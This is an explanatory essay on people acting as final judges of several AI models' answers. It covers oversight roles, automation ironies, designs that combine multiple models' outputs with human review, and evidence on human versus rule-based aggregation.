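# People as final judges of what several AI models say

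## What it means for a person to be the final judge of AI answers

People who work with AI models (programs such as Claude, GPT and Gemini that answer questions in ordinary prose) often ask several of them the same question, compare the answers and decide what to believe. This makes the person something like a judge hearing several expert witnesses, at least one of whom is sometimes wrong.

Suppose an analyst has to write a memo on whether two common drugs are dangerous to take together. She asks four AI models. Three answer no, and the fourth answers yes and cites a paper. She reads the answers, makes up her mind and writes the memo. The doctors who receive it then act on it.

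The analyst is the operator, the person who gathers the models' outputs and decides what to accept. The four models are a panel, a set of models that answer the same question. Four runs of a single model would also be a panel, since a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studies such panels with a three-step procedure, the judge-advisor system, in which a person gives a first answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. The analyst didn't record a first answer, so neither she nor anyone else can later work out whether the models changed her mind.

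A claim is a statement in a model's output that is either true or false. "The combination is dangerous" barely qualifies, because "dangerous" could mean anything from a headache to a fatal bleed. "Taking both drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding" is more precise. The fourth model's answer also contains at least two claims about the paper, that it exists and that it reports what the model attributes to it. Either could be false even if the drugs do interact. Advice that doctors should avoid the combination differs from these claims because a paper on bleeding can't settle it. The advice also depends on how bad the alternatives are and how much risk a patient will accept.

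Synthesis is making one answer out of several. The analyst could choose the answer she finds best, take a vote, average the models' probabilities if they gave any, or write an answer that none of them gave ("probably safe, with one report of bleeding in older patients"). She can also leave this to a model. In Model Council, which the search company Perplexity launched in February 2026, three models answer each query and a fourth merges their answers, according to Thomson Reuters. The user still has to decide whether to accept the merged answer.

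The final judge of a claim is the person whose verdict stands without further review. If nobody checks the memo before the doctors act on it, the analyst is the final judge. A verdict can stand and still be false. Justice Robert Jackson made a similar point in *Brown v. Allen* (1953), where he described the U.S. Supreme Court as "infallible only because we are final". The conference paper *Final But Not Infallible. Two Dimensions Of Judicial Decisions* (1998) discusses an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who compared a judge to an umpire. Players cannot challenge the umpire's ruling on the score, but the ruling can be wrong because the umpire has a duty to apply a scoring rule. If the score were whatever the umpire chose, Hart wrote, people would be playing a different game, which he called "scorer's discretion".

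Kristan, in *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality*, objects that Hart's distinction produces a contradiction in law, since it would sometimes be legally correct to do what is not legally correct. Courts are open to this objection because their verdicts partly create the facts they announce. A person whom a court finds guilty, for example, is guilty for legal purposes. The analyst's memo, however, has no effect on whether the drugs interact. A weaker form of the puzzle remains in the clinic, where a doctor may act properly in following a memo that is wrong, but that puzzle is about the doctor's conduct and does not affect whether the claim is true.

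### Judge, approver and bearer of blame

A person in the analyst's position is usually called the "human in the loop", a confusing term because it covers several different roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the human is there to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the human's responses are used for further training. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers might want such a person to play, including correcting errors, slowing the system down and keeping a job in existence. It adds that lawmakers rarely state which role they have in mind.

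To decide how much to trust a memo, a reader needs to distinguish only three roles. The judge weighs the evidence for and against a claim and reaches a verdict based on it. The approver signs the memo, which cannot go out without that signature, whatever the approver considered before signing. The bearer of blame answers for the memo if a patient is harmed. One person may fill all three roles, as the analyst probably does, or an organisation may divide them, so that the analyst judges, the head of department signs and the hospital faces the lawsuit.

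A person can approve an AI's answer without judging it, as Baum and Laux (2026) explain in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. On their definition, a human is "in the loop" if the process can produce no decision without that human's contribution. A person is "on the loop" if the process runs by itself but the person can stop or alter it. So a rule that the computer acts only if someone approves puts a person in the loop, and a rule that it acts unless someone objects within a minute puts a person on the loop, although the two may feel much the same to the person at the screen. Being in the loop doesn't require thought, and Baum and Laux conclude that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, but does so without genuine judgement, is necessary to the process but does not oversee it. This is more likely when there are many decisions to approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic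 AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest form of human control, but also the one that turns into rubber-stamping when too many cases arrive.

A person can also be blamed for a decision that she had little chance to judge properly. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may legitimately be held responsible for a decision if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. An analyst with a free afternoon and access to the medical literature plausibly meets that condition, but one with forty memos due by five o'clock does not, even though her name is still on them. Crootof and colleagues use M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs liability without any real ability to affect the outcome. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes a less obvious case in between, in which the operator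 remains responsible for the final decision but the system shifts her attention and confidence in ways that shape her judgement.

### Two operators with the same verdict

Two operators each receive the four answers. One, the checker, opens the cited paper and finds that it concerns rats at many times the human dose. The checker then searches for studies in patients, finds several that show no harm, and writes that the combination is not dangerous at normal doses. The other, the counter, counts three answers against one and writes the same sentence, which happens to be correct.

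The difference between the checker and the counter shows up only when the paper or the models' answers change. If the paper had described thirty patients with serious bleeding, the checker would have written the opposite memo and the counter would have written the same one. If the paper had stayed as it was but three models had answered yes and one no, only the counter's verdict would have changed. The checker's verdict depends on evidence about the drugs, while the counter's depends on the vote. The counter is therefore applying a majority rule, which a line of code could do just as well and faster.

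Baum and Laux point out that two people in the same causal position can differ in whether they form their judgement independently of the system or through it, and that the value of having a person there often depends on which they do.

The checker may still misread the paper, and over several hundred memos the counter could be right more often. The test identifies where a verdict gets its information, which is also useful in less clear cases. An operator might read only the fourth model's summary of the paper, find it convincing and side with the minority. She has used some judgement and has not simply accepted the majority's answer. But all the information she weighed came from the panel, so if the summary misreports the paper, she can notice only if it sounds odd.

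A supervisor who sees only the finished memos cannot tell who checked the answers and who just counted how many models agreed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists, as one remedy, requiring operators to document their reasons when they agree with a system as well as when they overrule it. That would help here if the operators wrote down what they really did.

### The argument for trusting the operator

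The case for letting the analyst's verdict stand runs roughly as follows:

1. Differences between models expose errors, and agreement between them signals truth.
2. The operator can tell a right answer from a wrong one.
3. The operator will use that ability in routine work.
4. The operator's verdict is more accurate than what the best model, or a fixed rule, would give.
5. Someone answerable must have the last word.

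So people can rely on the operator as the final arbiter.

Products like Model Council are based on Premise 1. CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* reports that models perform very differently from task to task and that none is consistently best. According to a Thomson Reuters article, Perplexity promotes Model Council on the idea that agreement between the models indicates confidence and that disagreement is also informative, but the article warns that agreement can be dangerous. *Using an AI Council to Improve Reasoning Verification and Decision Making* (2026), a post on a Duke University site, recommends a council of AI perspectives for questions where accuracy matters, though its introduction raises the possibility that "they're all biased and bad".

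That possibility would refute the premise, whose two halves can fail separately. Disagreement exposes an error only when some model gets right what another gets wrong. If all four models share most of their errors, the analyst will usually see no disagreement when they are wrong. Agreement is evidence of truth only to the extent that the models reach their answers independently. If three of them took "no" from the same outdated handbook, their agreement is no better evidence than the handbook alone. Finding that models in agreement are wrong nearly as often as one model alone would refute the second half.

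Premise 2 is about ability under good conditions. We can test it by giving operators enough time, a reason to care and a mixture of right and wrong answers, and seeing which ones they accept. If they accept wrong answers about as readily as right ones, the premise is false for that kind of claim. The test has to count right answers rejected as well as wrong answers accepted, because an operator who rejects everything will catch every error. The result may vary a good deal with the kind of claim. For example, an analyst who is good at spotting a misquoted dosage may usually miss a faulty argument about liver enzymes.

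An operator can have the ability to catch errors and not use it. Premise 3 would fail if people who catch errors in a test miss the same errors on an ordinary working day because of haste, boredom or automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Showing that analysts can check citations is therefore not evidence that they do so in their daily work.

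Premise 4 is a comparison, which people easily forget to make. An operator may catch real errors and still leave the results worse. Suppose the majority of the panel is right in 90 memos out of 100. The analyst corrects 4 of the 10 wrong ones but overrules the majority in 5 of the 90 it got right, which leaves 89 right. She will remember the four errors she caught but may never learn of the five she introduced. A test of the premise would give the same questions to the operator, the best single model and a fixed rule such as a majority vote. The premise is refuted if the operator does no better. The comparison is fair only if someone picks the "best model" in advance, because picking it once the right answers are known gives it an advantage it wouldn't have in practice.

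Premises 1 to 3 are mostly reasons to expect premise 4. If somebody measured the operator's advantage directly and found it large, how it arose would matter less, except for predicting whether it would last.

Premise 5 is a different kind of claim because it concerns authority, so no accuracy score can refute it. Some laws are similar in that they require human oversight of high-risk systems. One could argue against the premise by showing that answerability does not require a person with the last word, for instance because a hospital can answer for a voting rule it adopts much as it answers for its equipment. One could also show that the person with the last word lacks the power, information, judgement and time that Crootof and colleagues call for, which would make that person answerable in name only.

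Premise 5 could be true while premise 4 is false. The analyst would then have the final say, but she would do best to write down the result of the vote. She would be approving that result and taking the blame if it was wrong. An organisation might have decent reasons to want that arrangement, but her signature would give the doctors no further reason to believe the memo.

### The operator left to supervise the machine

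The worry about premises 2 and 3 is much older than language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, where automatic systems had taken over routine control and left a human operator to watch them. She observed that engineers install the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator therefore has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes special training or special displays. When the computer decides faster than a person can, on more factors and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable, a task Bainbridge called impossible. If engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human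 judgement should settle what is acceptable.

The analyst is in a similar position if she consults the models because they know more pharmacology than she does. Her own knowledge may also shrink. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they build it up only through practice with feedback. She concluded that the operators of her day were relying on skills from years of manual control, which their successors would not have. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one. They hold that extended use weakens the abilities people need for oversight.

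Two of Bainbridge's minor observations apply to the drug memo. Plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The counter's memo is that kind of log. She also pointed out that an alarm can relieve a tired operator of watching, but someone then has to notice when the alarm is broken. The analyst's alarm is disagreement among the panel's four models, which doesn't occur when they all make the same mistake.

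The parallel has limits, and Bainbridge herself identified one. The impossible task was to check a faster machine while it ran, and she concluded that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later essay on her paper, goes further and argues that few of designers' solutions would work without the variability in human performance that designers tend to regard as a liability. An analyst who breaks her routine to look up a citation is an example of this variability. Unlike the operator in a control room, she can usually put the memo off until tomorrow. Her task is also easier than the comparison suggests, because finding out whether a paper reports bleeding in patients takes far less knowledge of pharmacology than predicting the bleeding would.

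## Ways to combine several models' outputs with a person in the loop

The analyst in the drug example had four complete answers to read. Much of the software that combines models gives the operator less. It may withhold the models' names, merge the sentences they share, let one model rewrite the others' work, or call the operator only when the models disagree. These choices determine which errors the operator can notice, however good her judgement is.

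### Side-by-side display

In the simplest design, the operator sees two or more models' answers to her question side by side and picks one. The French government runs a public site that works this way, which Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe in *compar:IA*. The user types any question, and two of about a hundred models answer it. The site hides the models' names until the user has voted for the answer she prefers, so that a model's reputation cannot sway the vote. By February 2026, the site had collected more than 250,000 votes.

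Nobody compares these votes with a correct answer. Termignon and colleagues say that their ranking of models reflects what users prefer, not how well the models perform particular tasks. Users can vote even when both answers are wrong. If such a site picked two of the analyst's four models at random, it would pick two that answered no half the time. She would then choose between two versions of "no", perhaps by style, and would not learn of the cited paper.

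With all four answers on the screen, she could see the dissent if she read that far. In *LLMartini*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 19 people a site that showed four models side by side and followed them for a week. In interviews, users said that one or two models were enough for factual questions, because the answers varied little, but that they wanted more for creative work. So they compared the fewest answers on factual questions, where an answer can be false. They also said that an unexpected detail made an answer seem more thorough and therefore more reliable. The fourth model's citation is such a detail, and it would look just as impressive if the model had invented the paper.

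### Composing an answer from segments

Instead of picking one answer, an operator can take a paragraph from one model and a table from another. Shi and colleagues built LLMartini to spare people the copying and pasting. It works as follows:

1. The system classifies the request. It runs all four models if the operator wants new content written, and by default only two for other requests, such as looking up a fact.
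2. The operator selects the answers she wants to combine.
3. A model cuts each answer into sentences or paragraphs and looks for ones that match in meaning. If the answers differ too much, it recommends a side-by-side view.
4. It merges passages that several models share, keeps those that only one model produced, and keeps both versions where the models differ on the same point.
5. A further pass smooths the wording.
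6. The operator reads a single document, in which she can switch between versions, hide passages or rewrite them.

A passage from a single model appears in that model's colour, while one on which several models agree has no colour. Shi and colleagues intend the lack of colour partly as a sign of "high consensus and reliability", and some users treated the merged passages as a filter for trustworthy information.

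The analyst would see the three "no" answers merged into one plain sentence and the fourth model's citation in colour, which is useful if the fourth model is right. But its conflicting "yes" might be hidden behind an arrow that appears only when she moves the cursor over the sentence. If all four models made the same mistake, the mistake would be in the plain text, which the design gives her the least reason to check.

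Shi and colleagues had 18 people each complete 12 tasks with LLMartini and 12 by switching between browser tabs. Half started with each method. Tasks took an average of 2.59 minutes with LLMartini and 3.40 minutes with tabs, excluding time spent thinking up the question and waiting for the models. Participants also rated LLMartini easier to use (76 against 50 on a 100-point usability scale) and less taxing.

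The study did not measure whether the finished answers were correct. A task ended when the user accepted an answer, so someone who quickly accepted a false claim would have lowered the average time. Participants also made up their own tasks, which would have made the answers difficult to score. Some participants noticed that LLMartini dropped details when it merged long answers and went back to the originals to check, but a person who doesn't notice the missing details has no reason to do so.

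### Councils

In a council, the models compare and merge the answers themselves. The best-known version is LLM Council, code that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published in November 2025. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) reproduces his description, in which several models answer a question and "review and rank each other's work" before a "Chairman LLM" writes the final response. Karpathy wrote the code over a weekend for fun, and VentureBeat quotes his warning that he would not support it.

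*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) adapts this code to diagnose eye disease. Four models read the same case and answer without seeing one another's work. Each model then receives all four answers, labelled A to D, and ranks them, including its own. One of the four models, the chair, then receives the case, the four answers and the four reviews, and writes one diagnosis and treatment plan. For each council, the researchers chose the member ranked highest on Arena as chair. Arena is a public site that ranks models by side-by-side votes like those on compar:IA, so users' preferences determined which model writes the answer the operator reads.

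On 100 written cases, a council of leading commercial models gave the right diagnosis 95.0% of the time, against an average of 90.8% for its four members. The share of answers containing potentially harmful advice fell from 22.5% to 10.0%. Councils of cheaper models gained more. The council therefore improves on asking a member at random, but an operator would more naturally ask the best member, which is harder to beat. An AI judge graded the answers against solutions written by eye specialists. No person took part in the council's decisions, so the results don't show what an operator would do with the council's draft.

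That draft could easily mislead the analyst about how much the panel disagreed. Three models that believe the drugs are safe may rank the fourth model's answer last, and the chair may leave it out. In the eye study, the researchers made the chair's answer look the same as a single model's so that the judge could not tell them apart. That was sensible for a fair test, but an operator who received such an answer would not see that any model had disagreed.

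Microsoft's research assistant, Researcher, has one mode that shows users where models disagree and another that does not. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), a Microsoft blog post by gauravanand, describes both. In Council, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report, and a judge model summarises where they agree, where they differ and what only one of them found. According to Microsoft's help page, users can read both reports and choose one or combine them, but the feature is available only to customers in an early-access programme. In Critique, the default mode, one model drafts a report and a second revises it, and the user receives the final version. The company says Critique raised the factual accuracy score by 2.58 points over a single model on a set of 100 research tasks. An OpenAI model did the grading, and OpenAI's models also help to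 write the reports.

Critique can remove an error before the user wastes time on it, but it can also replace a correct statement with a false one. A user who reads only the final report cannot tell that the models disagreed.

### Consensus with human review of disagreements

When there are thousands of questions, nobody can read every answer. A common solution is to accept what the models agree on and send the rest to a person. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus*, call their version MCHR, for Multi-LLM Consensus with Human Review. For a panel of any size, the algorithm is roughly this:

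1. Put the same question to every model, without showing any model another's answer.
2. If all the answers match, accept that answer and stop.
3. If most of them match and the confidence score is at least 0.8, accept the majority's answer and stop.
4. Otherwise, show the operator the answers, the models' reasoning and the points where they differ. Accept whatever she decides.
5. Now and then, pick an accepted answer at random and have the operator check it.

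It is not entirely clear whether Yuan and colleagues used step 3. Their description of the method implies that they did, but in their results they count only full agreement as automatic, so they may have sent every disagreement to a person.

On the drug question, three models answer no and one answers yes. Without step 3, the question goes to the analyst, who sees the citation and can open the paper. With step 3, the system accepts "no" if the three models report a confidence of 0.9, and the analyst never learns that the paper exists.

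Suppose the combination does cause bleeding, but all four models answer no because they learned it from the same outdated handbook. Step 2 accepts the answer. However expert the analyst is, she can't correct the error unless it comes up in the random checks in step 5, because the system otherwise sends her only questions on which the models disagree.

If the system sends every disagreement to the operator, the share of final answers that are wrong is

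*E* = *s* + *d* × *h*

where *s* is the share of all questions on which the models agree on a wrong answer, *d* is the share that goes to the operator, and *h* is how often she gets those wrong. Training the operator or giving her more time can reduce *h*, but even a perfect operator leaves *s* untouched.

In the MCHR study, Yuan and colleagues used three models from 2024 to label 2,770 pieces of code in four tasks of increasing difficulty. Three experienced developers supplied the correct labels. The table gives the percentage of labels that were right and the percentage of cases that went to a person.

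| Task | Best single model | MCHR overall | Labels accepted automatically | Labels a person reviewed | Cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this JavaScript? | 98.6 | 98.1 | 99.1 | none | 0 |
| Is this web development? | 92.9 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 6.7 |
| Which of five kinds of web code is it? | 85.7 | 94.1 | 91.5 | 100 | 33.3 |
| What is it, if it fits none of the five? | 45.2 | 85.5 | 83.6 | 96.0 | 67.2 |

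In the third task, people reviewed a third of the cases and got all of them right. The models agreed on the other two thirds, and 8.5% of those labels were wrong, which comes to 5.7% of all cases. The total error was 5.9%, so nearly all the remaining mistakes were in cases that no person had reviewed.

Yuan and colleagues report that MCHR cut annotation time by 32% to 100% while keeping accuracy between 85.5% and 98%. The time savings for the four tasks (100%, 92%, 66% and 32%) are almost exactly the shares of cases that nobody reviewed. They give no measured review times, and their figures make sense only if reviewing a case takes as long as labelling it from scratch. Reading three models' reasoning could make review slower than that, or the highlighted differences could make it faster.

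The accuracy figures have problems too. In the hardest task, MCHR seems to have almost doubled the accuracy of the best single model, but people decided two thirds of the cases, so much of the gain may have come from them. The figures for that task are also inconsistent. If 67.2% of labels were 96% accurate and the rest were 83.6% accurate, overall accuracy should be about 92%, not 85.5%. In the easiest task, where no case went to a person, the automatic and overall figures should be identical, but they differ. The general pattern is believable, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

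The hardest task also shows that it can be difficult to tell whether answers match. One label might be "hardware description" and another "HDL programming", which mean the same thing. A strict comparison sends such cases to a person unnecessarily, while a loose one may treat "safe" and "safe at low doses" as the same answer.

The size of *s* depends on how often models fail together. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) uses a similar system to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906, and assumes that two models from different companies make errors independently. If one model is wrong on 8.7% of fields (a field is one item in a doctor's entry, such as the name or the address) and the other on 4.4%, both are wrong on at most 0.087 × 0.044, or about 0.4%, and they give the same wrong answer even less often. Without independence, both could be wrong on up to 4.4% of fields,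 the better model's error rate, so more than ten times as many errors could slip through.

Yi tried to catch such errors by running two separate systems, each with its own pair of models and its own human reviewer, and sending any difference between their results to a final reviewer. On a test page with 76 entries, or about 380 fields, two errors survived. One was in the name Taibout, which the printer had split with a hyphen. Both models in the first system read it as "Taitbout", so the system accepted that reading without human review. In the second system, one model read "Taitbout" and the other "Taihout", and the human reviewer chose "Taitbout". Because the two systems then agreed, the name never went to the final reviewer. Yi blames the poor print, which could mislead people and models alike.

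The random checks in step 5 are the only part of the algorithm that can find these errors, and there need to be many of them. When Yi applied the system to 13,595 fields, a person checked 60 of the fields on which the models had agreed and found no mistakes. But if 5% of those fields were wrong, a sample of 60 would still contain no mistakes about one time in twenty. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two AI judges assessed whether AI tutors gave in to students' mistakes. The researchers re-examined 100 randomly chosen cases on which the judges agreed and overturned 10 of the judgments.

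Companies have adopted this design because it saves work. *LLMs as a Jury* (Roche, 2025) describes how the publisher Elsevier evaluates its AI search tools. Two models score each result from 1 to 5, and people settle disagreements and spot-check some of the agreed scores. Elsevier says this has cut its experts' workload by more than 80%. Previously, comparing four AI models had taken 45 experts four weeks. The article does not report how many mistakes the spot checks find, so readers cannot judge whether the saving was worth it.

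### Escalation and deferral

A system can also decide when to involve a person without comparing models. Under an escalation rule, the AI gives an answer and a confidence level. The system accepts the answer if the confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise a person reviews it. Deferral is similar, except that the AI passes the case on instead of answering. The AI may be one model or a panel, as in step 3 of MCHR.

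The confidence threshold for sending answers to a person matters less than whether the model's low-confidence answers tend to be the wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 drug questions and gets 20 wrong, and the system sends the 25 least confident answers to an analyst who corrects every error she sees. If those 25 include 15 of the errors, the final score is 95 out of 100. If the model's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, reviewing 25 answers will catch only about 5 errors, and the score will be about 85.

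*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to choose such a rule. An organisation first decides how reliable the AI and the person together must be. It runs the AI on cases with known answers, then replays the results under different rules to work out the reliability and cost of each. This requires assuming what the reviewer will do with the cases she receives. The organisation picks the cheapest rule that reaches the target, stops adjusting it, and tests it on new cases, because a rule can look good merely by fitting the cases used to choose it.

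They applied the method to AI systems that audit hospital records, for example to check whether a patient's kidneys were injured after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, so an organisation that looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer Sonnet 5. To reach a target of 76%, however, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%.

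When a system escalates only low-confidence answers, the person doesn't see errors that the AI makes with high confidence. If the fourth model misreports the rat study with a confidence of 0.95, the analyst won't see that answer. Disagreement among a panel of models might have exposed the error. However, escalation can catch a wrong answer that every model gives with low confidence, which a consensus rule cannot. A system could use both triggers, but the operator would have more cases to review.

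### Answering before seeing the panel

The last design is the judge-advisor procedure that Tsuchiya and Baba used. The operator first records her own answer. The system then shows her the panel's answers, and she may change hers.

An analyst who answers first can notice a conflict even when all the models agree with each other. In the earlier case where the drugs do cause bleeding and four models answer that they don't, an analyst who has already found reports of bleeding in patients will notice that the models contradict her. She may still give in to four confident answers, but she has had the chance to object. If she knows nothing about the drugs, her first answer is a guess and she learns little from the conflict.

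Two projects that check human work with AI come close to this design, although they bring in other people to settle the conflicts. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) tests whether models can spot statements in a summary that the original text doesn't support. People labelled the summaries first, and two models then judged them independently. Where both models contradicted the human label, new reviewers sided with the models about 71% of the time on one collection of summaries and 87% on the other. The reviewers looked only at these cases, so the figures don't show that the models were better overall. But they suggest that a person who answers first and then finds that all the models disagree with her should often change her mind.

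*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) applies the same order to medical text. Annotators look for factual errors, GPT-5 looks for ones they missed, and other people settle the differences. Most of the 834 passages that reached this last stage turned out to contain an error. Passages with errors that both the annotators and GPT-5 missed would not normally have reached it, so the method still has a blind spot, though a smaller one than MCHR's because a person must also miss the error.

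The operator has to answer every question herself first, which removes most of the time saving that made the models attractive. Answering first may also make her a better judge, but that is a separate question, as it is for designs in which models debate in front of her.

The table sets out what each design can do for an operator who reads what it puts in front of her.

| Design | Errors it can catch | Errors it hides | Operator time |
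|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side display | Those that at least one displayed model avoids | Those that all displayed models share | High: she reads every answer |
| Composition from segments | Those where the models differ | Shared errors, which look like reliable text, and details lost in merging | Medium: about a quarter less than with browser tabs in the LLMartini study |
| Council with a chair | Those that the reviewing models or the chair recognise | Shared errors, and correct dissent that the chair leaves out | Low if she reads only the draft, high if she also reads the original answers |
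| Consensus with human review | Those where the models differ | All unanimous errors outside the random checks | Depends on disagreement: 0% to 67% of cases in MCHR |
| Escalation or deferral | Those where the AI reports low confidence | Confident errors | Depends on the threshold: 30% and 39% of cases for the two hospital-audit systems |
| Operator answers first | Those that conflict with her own answer, even if the models are unanimous | Errors she shares with the panel | Highest: she answers every question and then reads the panel's answers |

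## Human synthesis compared with a fixed rule

Whichever of these designs the analyst uses, either she or a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, must combine the four answers into one. Premise 4 in the argument for trusting her holds only if she does this better than the rule. Psychologists have compared people with fixed rules since the 1950s, and the rules have usually done as well or better. But most of those tests gave the person and the rule the same information, whereas an analyst who opens the cited paper has information that a vote count leaves out.

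### Choosing, averaging, voting and composing

Whether the analyst can choose, average, vote or compose depends on the form the answers take.

Averaging makes sense for quantities that every model estimates with some error. Suppose she asks how many patients in 10,000 will have a serious bleed in a year on both drugs, and the models answer 20, 30, 40 and 50. The average is 35. If the last model misplaces a decimal point and answers 500, the average jumps to 147.5, but the median (here the midpoint of the two middle values) stays at 35. Averaging does not work for a fact that a model either gets right or wrong, such as a publication date. If two models date the cited paper to 1998 and two date it to 2012, the average is 2005, which no model gave.

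For a yes-or-no claim, the analyst can take a vote or, if the models state probabilities, average those. The two methods can give different results because a vote ignores how confident each model is. If three models put the probability that the combination causes bleeding at 40% and the fourth puts it at 95%, the vote is three to one against the claim, but the average probability is about 54%. *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) reports that the average of several people's probabilities is generally better than the individual ones. Averaging helps the analyst only if the models' probabilities carry information. A model that gives 95% for every claim will distort the average.

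Nobody can average two paragraphs of prose, so a fixed rule can help only after someone has split the text into separate claims and judged which of them match. A human judge can choose one of the paragraphs or write a new one. Writing a new one is the most flexible method and the hardest to score, since the new paragraph may contain a claim that no model made.

### Why averaging works

Suppose the true number is 100 and two models estimate 80 and 130. They miss by 20 and 30, so their average miss is 25. The average of their estimates is 105, which misses by only 5, because one estimate is too low and the other too high, so the errors mostly cancel. Now suppose the models estimate 120 and 130. They miss by 20 and 30 again, but the average of their estimates is 125, which misses by 25, because both estimates are too high and the errors don't cancel. This is the same as the models' average miss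 and worse than the better model's miss of 20.

*Intuitions About Combining Opinions* uses the term "bracketing" for cases in which the estimates fall on either side of the truth. The average of the estimates is more accurate than the average judge when there is bracketing, and equally accurate when there isn't. Averaging therefore never does worse than picking a source at random would do in the long run. Many participants in the paper's experiments wrongly thought that averaging two people's estimates would be no more accurate than the average person.

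More sources help, up to a point. If every source has the same bias *b*, and its remaining error is random, independent of the others and has variance *σ*², the expected squared error of an average of *n* sources is

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*

Averaging reduces only random error, so it approaches the truth only if the bias is small (Yaniv et al., 2012). If sources share a bias of 10 and each has a standard deviation of 20, the expected squared error is 500 for one source and 200 for the average of four, but no number of sources can bring it below 100. A mistake that all four models took from one handbook would remain after averaging.

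### When choosing is better

Averaging a good source with a terrible one can give a worse answer than the good source alone. In Soll and Larrick's (2009) PAR model, whether a person should pick one source instead of averaging depends on the probability of spotting the better source (P), the gap in ability between the sources (A), and redundancy (R), or how much the sources repeat the same information.

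Suppose two models give unbiased estimates with independent errors, and the worse one has *k* times the error variance of the better one, *v*. Their average has variance (1 + *k*)*v*/4, which is less than *v* whenever *k* is below 3. So even an analyst who always knows which model is better should average the two, unless the worse one has more than three times the error variance. She won't always know, and if *k* is 5, choosing beats averaging only if she picks the better model more than 87.5% of the time. Shared errors favour choosing, because averaging cancels less of the error when models make the same mistakes.

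In four experiments, Soll and Larrick found that people chose one of two estimates in nearly half of cases and took a plain average in only about a fifth. In the rest, they gave the estimates unequal weights. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Soll (2013) describes people as sceptical of averaging and inclined to "chase the expert", which often makes them less accurate, though he adds that chasing can do well. Tsuchiya and Baba's summary of the wider research similarly says that people like to evaluate and select opinions but rarely beat simple aggregation.

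An earlier manuscript, also called *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), proposes averaging a few of the best judges as a compromise. In four studies, this did at least as well as averaging the whole crowd under a wide range of conditions, and people found it appealing. An operator with ten models could average the best four if she has records showing which those are.

### Experts against formulas

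The older dispute is about how professionals such as psychologists and parole officers should combine test scores, interviews and life histories to predict what somebody will do. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* distinguishes two methods. In the clinical method, a person thinks the case over informally and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or other fixed procedure produces the prediction. An analyst who reads four models' answers and makes up her mind is using the clinical method.

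The psychologist Paul Meehl started the dispute with a 1954 book that reviewed about twenty comparisons. In almost all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) wrote that, for a fair comparison, the person and the formula should work from the same data, and researchers should test the formula on cases that weren't used to build it.

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg compared clinicians with a fixed rule at telling from a personality questionnaire whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic. The rule added three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracted two others. It was right for 70% of patients, and the best of the 29 clinicians was right for 67%. In a later test, judges saw the rule's answer for each patient and could use it or not. They improved somewhat, but every one of them would have done better by always following the rule. An analyst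 is in a similar position when her screen shows the majority verdict of several AI models and she may overrule it.

Grove and Meehl gathered 136 studies and found the mechanical method almost always equal or superior to clinical judgment. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the results of many studies and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The average advantage is modest, but a rule is also faster and cheaper than a clinician, so there is usually reason to use the rule even when the two are about equally accurate.

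The rule can be very crude. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes contrasts "proper" linear models, whose weights best fit past outcomes, with "improper" ones, whose weights are set some other way. He argues that even an improper model that weights every input equally tends to beat expert intuition, because people are good at picking out what matters but bad at combining it. A majority vote is an equal-weight formula with one input per model. If Dawes is right, the analyst's judgement is most useful in deciding which models to ask and which claims to extract, and she should let the rule combine the results.

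### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the standard defence of human judgement. If a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. It has no input for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data behind it.

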